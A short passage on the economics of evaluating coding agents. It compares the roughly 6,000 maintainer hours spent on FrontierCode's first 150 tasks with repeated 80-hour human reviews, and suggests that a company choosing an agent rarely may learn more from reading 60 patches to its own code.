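Reviewers have to repeat their work for every model, while a benchmark's criteria can be reused. At 40 hours per task, FrontierCode's first 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours of maintainers' time, enough for 75 of the 80-hour reviews. That much work is justified for a laboratory that tests dozens of models and settings a year, or for a benchmark that many laboratories share. A company that chooses a coding agent once or twice a year would learn more from reading 60 patches to its own code.
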